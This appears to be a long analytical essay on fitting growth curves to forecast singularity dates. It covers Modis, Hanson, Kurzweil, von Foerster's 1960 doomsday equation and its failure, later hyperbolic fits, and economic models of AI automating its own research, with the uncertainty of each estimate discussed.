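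The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because CRPS is in the units of the series. It therefore penalises overshooting an exponential much more than undershooting it, and a score based on logarithms might have rated the capable models better. The choice of score clearly mattered on a strategy game in the same experiment, where more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on full ranges at the longest horizon (−0.42), because a yes-or-no question doesn't penalise a forecast for how far it misses. A forecaster who is good at answering "will this happen by 2045?" may still give a poor range of dates.

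### One set of milestones, two futures

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Theodore Modis (2024) fits both a logistic pattern, which levels off, and an exponential one, which keeps accelerating, to 28 major milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. He collected the milestones from thirteen sources some twenty years ago, and Kurzweil used them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence for accelerating change.

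He assumes that all the milestones are equally important. He measures the complexity each one added as the inverse of the time until the next, so milestones that are closer together add more complexity. A forecast of complexity can be converted back into dates in the same way. For example, if a milestone's complexity is 0.0223, the next one should follow about 45 years later.

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
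| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential and logistic curves fit the past about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. The choice between a date in 2021 and one in 2515 therefore depends heavily on that one point. The logistic curve also places the last milestone almost exactly at its midpoint, so its estimate of later growth relies on data that end when the ceiling is only starting to have a visible effect.

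Modis's exponential has a blow-up date because he plots complexity against milestone number rather than time. Each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. Continuing the pattern gives infinitely many milestones by about the end of 2021.

Modis argues that no milestone on the scale of the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy has appeared in the last 25 years, although the exponential fit predicted five. This is strong evidence against that particular exponential but weaker evidence for the logistic, since a slower exponential could also have produced no milestone yet. The result also depends on what counts as a milestone. Someone who considers the language models of the 2020s as important as the Internet would say that the 29th milestone has already happened, later than the exponential fit predicted and earlier than the logistic fit predicted.

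### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also move to a faster rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He used estimates of world product (the total value of goods and services produced) going back two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population, because people lived near subsistence and extra production mainly supported more people.

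His preferred model has three modes and lets each one blend into the next either sharply or gradually.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way in 2000. World product was then doubling about every 15 years, and in the model this doubling time falls towards 6.3 years. For the period before hunting, Hanson adds the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about 16 times, once every 34 million years.

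To predict the next mode, he assumes that it will resemble the earlier ones. Each mode grew between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before, so dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the same factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Each mode also lasted for a limited number of doublings, so if industry lasts for as many as an earlier mode did, he can calculate when it will end.

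Predicted dates for the next transition vary widely. The three-mode model puts it in 1976 or 1996 if industry resembled farming or hunting, and in 2072 if it resembled brain growth. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Another model, which adds four exponentials, fits the same history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson nevertheless called the prediction "remarkably precise" and expected the new mode within about seventy years.

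Two or three earlier growth modes give little basis for predicting how long the next will last. If the lengths of the modes, counted in doublings, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the chance that the next length falls between the shortest and longest of n earlier ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. That is one in three for two earlier modes and one in two for three. Hanson would need nineteen earlier modes to get a 90% prediction interval this way. Industry has already lasted more doublings than either hunting or farming. The assumption that one distribution covers both animal brains and factories is also doubtful.

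Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth. Its doubling time for the industrial mode was nearly right, at 6.4 years, but it put the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that "timing estimates, therefore, seem less reliable than growth rate estimates". In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he admitted that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras is pretty poor.

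Others doubt that the modes exist. In the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that a model with about eight free parameters can fit almost any irregularity in the record. He cites estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% from then until the early 1900s. Growth of 0.6% is already much faster than in other farming societies, so it's hard to say when the industrial mode began. A defender replies that industry reached different countries at different times, which would smooth out a sharp break in the world total, but he concedes that the British figures support a more gradual account.

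If Hanson is right, there would be little warning of a move to faster growth. In his 2004 essay, he imagines a transition as gradual as the industrial one, starting from world growth of 6% a year. In the first year, growth rises by no more than a normal fluctuation, and over the next five years it goes to 8%, 14%, 50%, 150% and 500%. Someone who waited for two standard errors of evidence would have it only a few years before the economy was unrecognisable.

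### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but he argues that people who fit a single logistic curve have fitted it to the wrong thing. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each started slowly, improved quickly and approached a limit. As it neared that limit, the rewards for finding a replacement grew, and one arrived. Customers want calculations and don't much care what performs them, so the amount of computing a dollar buys can keep rising smoothly as one technology replaces another.

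If each technology improves computing a hundredfold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every ten years, computing improves ten-billion-fold in fifty years, doubling about every eighteen months. An analyst who studied only vacuum tubes would have forecast stagnation, which was right for vacuum tubes but very wrong for computers. Kurzweil goes further in his "law of accelerating returns", claiming that the growth rate itself rises, as in the double-exponential curve, partly because better technology helps people make the next improvement.

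This is a good argument against assuming that a slowdown in one technology will stop the whole trend. It is a weaker guide to dates, because the trend stays smooth only if each successor arrives on time. If one is five years late, so is everything after it. Kurzweil's five technologies give only four handovers, a small sample, and he chose a field in which successors did keep coming. That has not happened in every field. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, points out that the speed of the fastest mode of transport has barely changed since jet airliners appeared some seventy years ago. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to slow by 2020 and thought carbon nanotubes were their most likely successor, but the last entry in his 2024 data, a Google AI chip from 2023, is still an integrated circuit.

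Kurzweil based his threshold for 2045 on an estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which gives ten billion people a combined 10²⁶. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ operations per second annually, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. According to the essay, Kurzweil never explains why the factor should be a billion and not a million or a trillion. By his own projections, machines would exceed the combined capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, so the choice of factor accounts for more than a decade of the forecast.

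There was evidence for the acceleration when he made his prediction. According to a 2011 estimate that the essay cites, humanity's total computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. Extending this pattern gives about 10³⁵ operations per second by the mid-2040s.

But the price of computing hasn't fallen as fast as Kurzweil projected. His projection for 2023 was about 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares this with the data in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and reports a shortfall of two orders of magnitude, which puts the actual figure at about 10¹⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ from there takes almost forty doublings. According to the essay, $1,000 will probably buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at the very most. The table extends three possible rates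 of growth until they reach Kurzweil's level.

| Rate of growth from 2023 | Doubling time | Year $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average rate that Kurzweil's projection required | 8 months | 2049 |
| Enough to reach 10¹⁹ in 2045 | 1.3 years | 2076 |
| Enough to reach 10¹⁶ in 2045 | 3.3 years | 2155 |

Being a hundred times behind schedule would cause a delay of only about four years if growth now matched the rate he projected. Most of the delay comes from the slower rate, which applies to all forty doublings.

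Kurzweil could answer that his forecast never depended on computing per dollar. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045, and a company building an AI system can spend billions of dollars rather than a thousand. His 2024 book still argues from falling prices but gives no projected figures for them. His older predictions suggest that he has been better at predicting the direction of change than its timing. LessWrong volunteers reviewed 172 predictions he made in 1999 for the following ten years and judged 42% true and 46% false. For 105 predictions with a twenty-year deadline, the figures were 24% and 67%. Many of the ten-year predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020.

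## Fitting curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

Kurzweil's date depends on the threshold he chose. A hyperbolic curve needs no threshold because it reaches infinity at a fixed date, but that date is very sensitive to how fast growth is accelerating.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose a quantity takes a time d to double, and each later doubling takes a fraction s of the time of the one before. The doublings then take d, ds, ds² and so on. If s is below 1, this endless series has a finite sum:

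d + ds + ds² + … = d/(1 − s)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and s = 0.90, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The fiftieth takes about 19 hours and the hundredth about six minutes. If s is 0.95, they take 90 months in total, twice as long, because the formula divides by 1 − s, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

These two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 4.05 months in one and 4.28 in the other, a gap of about a week. The table shows how many months a quantity takes to grow by various amounts when its first doubling takes 4.5 months.

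| s | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | Infinitely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 18.4 | 29.3 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 20.4 | 36.1 | 90 |
| 0.98 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 225 |
| 1.00 (exponential) | 22.5 | 45.0 | never |

After growing 32-fold, the quantity with s = 0.90 is only two months ahead of the one with s = 0.95. Even a thousandfold threshold separates them by just seven months. The blow-up date is so much more sensitive because it also depends on all the later doublings, which nobody has observed. A forecaster who estimates s as 0.95, give or take 0.05, has a range that runs from 45 months to never. (Doublings can also go on shortening for ever without producing a blow-up date, as they do on the double-exponential curve, if s creeps up towards 1.)

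### The formula for the blow-up date

The continuous version of this process is the equation

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

where A is the growing quantity, c is a constant and ε is the excess exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = cA^ε, which rises as A rises. To solve the equation, collect the terms in A on one side and integrate from today's value, A₀:

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε = ct

As A goes to infinity, A^(−ε) goes to zero, and the time that remains is A₀^(−ε)/(εc). Since today's growth rate, g₀, is cA₀^ε, this simplifies to

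t* = 1/(εg₀)

with t* counted from today. At 10% growth and ε = 0.2, the blow-up comes in 50 years. If ε is really 0.1, it comes in 100 years, and if ε is 0.3, in 33. The two descriptions match when s = 2^(−ε), so doublings that shorten by a tenth each time correspond to an ε of about 0.15.

The formula also gives an estimate of the date from growth rates alone. On a hyperbolic curve, 1/g falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up. Suppose growth was 2% a year thirty years ago and is 2.5% now. Then 1/g has fallen from 50 to 40, and at that pace it will take another 120 years to reach zero. If the current rate is instead 2.6%, the wait is 100 years, and if it is 2.4%, the wait is 150. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in one growth rate, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most historical figures, moves the date by 20 or 30 years.

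### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the journal Science in November 1960. In *Doomsday*, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Mora and Amiot predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

Population biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles roughly follow one. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate and work together against hunger, disease and other hazards, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Their equation, dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), therefore has the growth rate rise with the number of people, N. It is the hyperbolic equation above with ε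 equal to 1/k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to have been copied from another. Then they used least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total squared error, to fit

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The fit gave a doomsday, t₀, of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, with K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, each doubling takes half the time left until doomsday. The paper prints 44.5% of the remaining time, but its formula gives 50%. In 1960, with 66 years left, the population would be expected to double by about 1994, again by 2010 and again by 2019.

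The choice of day was a joke, since an error of 5.5 years makes it impossible to pick one. The date 2026.87, rounded to two decimal places, covers about four days in mid-November, one of which is Friday the 13th, von Foerster's 115th birthday. According to MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster had trained as a magician, and his papers show the same feeling for an audience. An early plan for the article had humanity "choke" to death, which became our great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death" in the published version. He kept a straight face about the joke, and even wrote a withering reply to a letter in Science before learning that the letter was a joke too.

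It is therefore debatable how seriously to take the date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026 and wanted to show that a population needs to regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady. But many readers took the equation at face value. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it into the 1980s, usually without irony. When mathematicians and demographers called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and colleagues defended the mathematics. Whether or not they expected doomsday, they claimed in the paper that it could be predicted to within about ten years.

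### How the curve fared

The curve matched world population well for about three decades. The table compares it with the years in which the population passed each billion. Those years come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), in which the geophysicists Johansen and Sornette made a similar forecast. The growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

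| Year | Actual population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Actual growth | Growth on the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

For a while, the population grew even faster than the doomsday equation predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in Science in 2026, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that demographers' conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbola was more accurate.

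By then the forecast was already failing. It was still right about the number of people, but the growth rate had fallen behind the curve. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak of population growth in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Johansen and Sornette put it at 2.1% in 1970. The population itself stayed above the curve until around 1993, because it had started slightly above it and moved further ahead during the years of fastest growth. Anyone who checked only the number of people would not have seen a problem until more than twenty years after the peak.

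Von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity on November 13, 2026. A month before that date, the curve gave about two trillion people. The actual population was about 8.3 billion, a level the curve had passed in 2004. On November 13, Ars Technica reported that population growth had not kept accelerating, according to a summary in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The summary calls von Foerster's model exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark the occasion.

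### What the error of 5.5 years left out

Von Foerster and colleagues stated their uncertainty, which many later forecasters have not done. If 5.5 years is a standard error, the 95% range for doomsday runs from about 2016 to 2038. But the figure measures only how far t₀ can move before the curve fits the 24 estimates noticeably worse than the best fit does. It is valid only if the hyperbola is the right curve and remains so until t₀. The data stopped in 1958 and couldn't show whether growth would later depart from the curve, so the calculation gave no weight to that possibility, though growth did depart from it.

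Even a small chance each year that the acceleration would end would have made the predicted date much less likely. If that chance were 1%, the acceleration would have had only about a 51% chance of lasting the 66 years to 2026. At 2%, its chance of lasting that long would have been 26%. Someone who fully accepted the fit could therefore still have thought that doomsday would probably not come.

The paper describes its extrapolation as only 4% beyond the last observation, which is true of calendar time, since 68 years is about 4% of two millennia. But on its curve, population had doubled fewer than five times since the time of Christ and would have to double infinitely many times in those 68 years. The paper also estimates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors, like the ten years claimed for 1960,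 are all between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the predictions became more precise mainly because the date was getting closer.

Extended backwards, the curve implausibly places the first human about 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that even astronomers had not proposed a universe that old, and suggested that their own assumption about communication would be less meaningful that far back. They did not apply the same caution to the years ahead, when their equation would require the population to double within months.

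The demographer Dalkhat Ediev thinks falling child mortality explains both why the curve fit well and why it stopped fitting. He told the Austrian news agency APA that growth sped up largely because fewer children died, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Once child mortality was low, it had little further to fall. The number of children a woman can bear also has a biological limit, so Ediev thinks the curve could never have worked as a real forecast. Birth rates then fell too. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for the birth rate to be cut to about half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Ediev says this happened without a peoplo-stat, because people almost everywhere want about two children.

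Birchenall criticizes the model for treating temporary demographic conditions as a universal law. He imagines an observer in 200 BC who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming. That observer would have predicted that the world's population would reach today's size by the year 1000.

### Kremer's explanation

A hyperbola is more credible if there is a reason to expect one. The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates going back a million years. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it, so twice as many people should produce new technology about twice as fast. For most of history, better technology allowed the land to support more people, who produced still more technology. The percentage growth rate of the population should therefore be proportional to its size.

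Kremer found that, until recently, the world's population grew faster when it was larger. In his regression, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa combined) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. His theory predicts this order, but four or five cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in climate or in the animals available to farm.

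Kremer did not forecast a doomsday, because in his model people have fewer children once they become rich enough, which ends the acceleration. But the formula above can convert his regression into a date. Starting from three billion people in 1960, the regression gives growth of 1.57% a year with ε = 1, which puts the blow-up about 64 years later, in 2024. This almost matches von Foerster's date, since both describe much the same history. Kremer's work strengthens the case that the feedback was real. His model also explains why the acceleration ends, which a curve fitted to totals cannot do.

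### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

Johansen and Sornette extended the search to the economy. They used population and world output from year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index from 1790 (including reconstructed values for the years before it existed), another American index from 1871 and several regional share indices from the 1920s. All of them had grown faster than an exponential. They fitted the power law

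p = A + B(t_c − t)^z

where t_c is the blow-up date and z is a negative power. It is von Foerster's curve with a constant added.

They acknowledged that the data fixed the date poorly. A computer search for the best curve found many that fitted almost equally well, with typical errors that differed by no more than a few per cent. So they also set the date in advance, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and checked whether the data then fell on a straight line on logarithmic scales. Later dates matched the recent data better and the older data worse, so the preferred date depended partly on which centuries they wanted the curve to fit.

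With the date left free, the best fits gave 2078 for population and 2068 and 2067 for the two longest share indices. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable and added a term that makes the curve oscillate around its trend, with waves that get shorter as the blow-up approaches. With the oscillations, they got 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. They believed the waves might be a real feature of such systems, as they are in some physical ones. But a curve with extra parameters will usually follow the bumps in a record more closely even if plagues, wars and depressions caused them. As in 1960, the error of ten years applies only if the curve is right.

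Their population fit also implied a growth rate that was already too high in 1998. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is 1/ε divided by the time left. The best fit had a z of about −1.9, so 1/ε was about 1.9. With 80 years left, the population should have been growing by 2.4% a year, but it was growing by about 1.5%. The curve could fit well despite this error because it was matched to population size over two thousand years, and the last few decades of slower growth had changed that size only modestly.

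### Roodman adds chance

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, dealt with irregular growth more directly in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and let random shocks affect growth at every moment. On a hyperbolic path, a century of good luck makes the economy larger, which makes it grow faster and reach infinity sooner. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for the date when output reaches infinity, with a median of 2047.

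Including random shocks in the model is a better way to state uncertainty than putting a margin around a smooth curve. It also let Roodman test how surprising each new figure would have been to someone who knew only the earlier ones. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth in recent decades has been slower. The shocks are independent of each other, so the model treats the recent slowdown as bad luck that doesn't make further bad luck more likely. Clements and Hendry's work on location shifts gives a reason to question that assumption.

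The date given by the blow-up formula depends heavily on the current growth rate. With Roodman's estimate of ε, about 0.55, a smooth curve would reach infinity 28 years after 2019 only if the world economy had been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It was growing by about 3%. Using 3% in the formula moves the date to around 2080, and that still assumes that growth will start to accelerate again.

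Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He also showed that if production uses up natural resources, a similar model can switch from explosive growth to collapse. He treated the result as a reason not to dismiss the possibility of radical change.

### Comparing the dates

Later fits give different dates. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. The curve for growth since then reaches infinity in 2030 when extended. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that von Foerster's equation fits reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100 if k is raised from 0.99 to 1.17.

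| Forecast | Data | Blow-up date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population, AD 0–1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Kremer (implied by his regression) | World population over a million years | about 2024 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple power law | World population, AD 0–1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple power law | Dow Jones index, 1790–2000 | 2068 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population and economic series | 2052 ± 10 |
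| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC–2019 | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | World population, 10,000 BC–2023 | 2030 |

The predicted dates span more than fifty years, although two of the forecasts have stated errors of ten years or less. Much of the spread comes from decisions made before fitting, such as which centuries to include and whether to fix the exponent. The clearest comparison is between the two simple fits to population, which both left the exponent free. Forty more years of data moved the date from 2027 to 2078, and this 51-year shift is about nine times the error stated in 1960. The date moved back by more years than had passed because growth had stopped accelerating, while the fitted curve still required it to accelerate.

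Agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Several forecasts use much the same population estimates, and historians estimated most of early world output from population, so the output series is not independent. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted two lists of great milestones in the history of life and the universe, which seem to provide a separate check, and got 2027 and 2029, very close to von Foerster's date. But they warn against treating the population and milestone patterns as the same process. The number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas only the pace of milestones does, and their total number rises much more slowly. Different mechanisms produce the two curves, and neither requires the dates to match.

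### Nordhaus looks for symptoms

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he revised for publication in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs would appear in an economy before computing caused explosive growth, rather than fitting a date. In his model, explosive growth can happen if machines replace human labour easily enough that a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Capital, which includes machines and software, would then receive a growing share of national income, and productivity would rise faster and faster.

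Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether a singularity is approaching, mostly for the American economy. Five came out negative, including the test for accelerating productivity. The other two showed trends toward a singularity, but these were so slow that it would be roughly a century away.

Unlike the fitted curves, Nordhaus's method could have detected that the required acceleration was missing. The doomsday equation would have failed a similar test by the 1980s, when population growth was falling while the curve required it to rise. But Nordhaus's data end before the language models of the 2020s, and if growth changes mode as abruptly as Hanson expects, the signs might appear only a few years beforehand. His result is good evidence that explosive growth was not under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

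### If nothing real can become infinite

Nothing real can become infinite, so all of these fits must fail at some point, and critics see no reason to care about the exact date when a curve reaches infinity.

Johansen and Sornette accept the premise but reply that a hyperbola can describe a real stretch of history, which then gives way to a new regime, as in a phase transition in physics. They add that real systems depart from the curve before it reaches infinity. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their date of 2052, and they took this as a sign that the transition had already begun. Eighty years is 4% of the period they studied, but it is also a human lifetime. A forecast that the regime will change sometime between 1970 and the 2050s is hard to prove wrong and not much use for planning. The same mathematics would have fitted a slowdown caused by famine, by a law limiting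 births or, as actually happened, by people choosing to have smaller families.

The date is hard to predict partly because these models treat time as continuous. Bellina and colleagues point out that a model which moves in steps never reaches infinity at a finite date, however fast it grows. For example, if dA/dt = 0.1A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity in year 10. If A instead increases once a year, by 0.1A², it is only about 6 in year 10. It passes 16,000 in year 15 and remains finite in every later year. Real growth has steps too, since children take years to become parents and factories take years to build. Explosive growth may still happen, but later than the continuous curve predicts.

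The blow-up date is more useful as a deadline by which the curve must fail, and a limit on the growth rate makes that deadline earlier. If growth cannot exceed g_max, a hyperbola must fail at least 1/(εg_max) before its blow-up. Suppose people in 1960 had assumed that the world population could not grow by more than 4% a year. Von Foerster's curve would reach that rate about 25 years before its blow-up, so it had to fail by 2002. With a limit of 3%, it had to fail by 1994. Unlike the blow-up date, these deadlines would have been correct forecasts, although growth had begun to slow well before either.

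Ediev still thinks that the doomsday equation may have captured something important. More people produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive, and this feedback could be real without being permanent. Birchenall writes that current rates of progress in technologies such as AI may likewise be real and have large consequences without making endlessly accelerating growth inevitable.

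## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Falling birth rates ended the acceleration of world population, but software might restart the feedback that Kremer described. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems amount to a larger research workforce, which produces better systems sooner. A company can copy a program in minutes, whereas a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on this feedback. Economists and AI researchers now model it with an equation from the same family as the doomsday equation, but they try to estimate its parameters from research records rather than from the growth curve alone.

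### From a research workforce to a growth curve

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the model in a simple form. (The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's Jack Clark.) They begin with an idea production function, which economists use to relate research effort to technical progress:

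dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The parameter λ measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

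g = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows. AI companies have so far offset this by hiring more people and buying more computers.

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of computer chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

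dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

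More efficient software clearly means more researchers, but the effect of more capable software is less clear. Chan and colleagues assume that greater capability also raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates separate returns for the two kinds of improvement. In its model, an explosion happens only if both returns are above 1. Returns of 1.9 for efficiency and 0.9 for capability would not be enough, although their average is 1.4.

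### Measuring r

If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must have risen together, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this method. It cites one estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, improves threefold a year, and another that the total staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If staff were the only input, r would be between 1.0 and 1.6. But research effort also includes the computing used for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. If total effort, including these inputs, grew fourfold a year, r would be only 0.8. The companies have not published the spending figures that would settle this.

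Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are far wider. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094 and another from about 0.4 to 2.7. Only the third, from about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in the debate "shakier than most people realize".

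More data of the same kind wouldn't remove all the doubt about r. The estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates too high. But most of them also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundaries.

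Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives r = 1.386 and ε = 0.39. The value of λ is surprising because the theory behind the equation normally takes it to be at most 1. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. The value of λ affects the date even if r is right, because ε equals β(r − 1). With λ = 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72 and ε would be 0.28, so the blow-up would take 40% longer from the same starting growth rate.

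### Seventeen months after full automation

To turn r into a time, Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. With ε = 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and get

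4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, without rounding and with β still at 1.01. It also shows when the ever shorter doublings would reach infinity.

| r | Doublings until growth is ten times faster | Time taken | Blow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | never | never | never |
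| 1.05 | 66 | 9.8 years | 10.9 years |
| 1.2 | 16 | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.386 | 8.5 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 9 months | 10 months |
| 2.094 | 3.0 | 8 months | 8 months |

Even across the central estimates, the time ranges from nine months to two and a half years, and the wider interval includes values for which the speed-up never happens. When r is 1.05, software would have to improve by a factor of nearly 10²⁰ before growth was ten times faster. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, which could well happen before software improves that much.

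All of these times start at full automation, when AI does all of the work of AI research, and that date is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", but don't give it a probability. Suppose that a forecaster's date for full automation has a standard deviation of four years, and that the explosion afterwards adds an independent standard deviation of seven months. The combined standard deviation is 4.04 years, so almost all of the uncertainty about the calendar date comes from the period before full automation.

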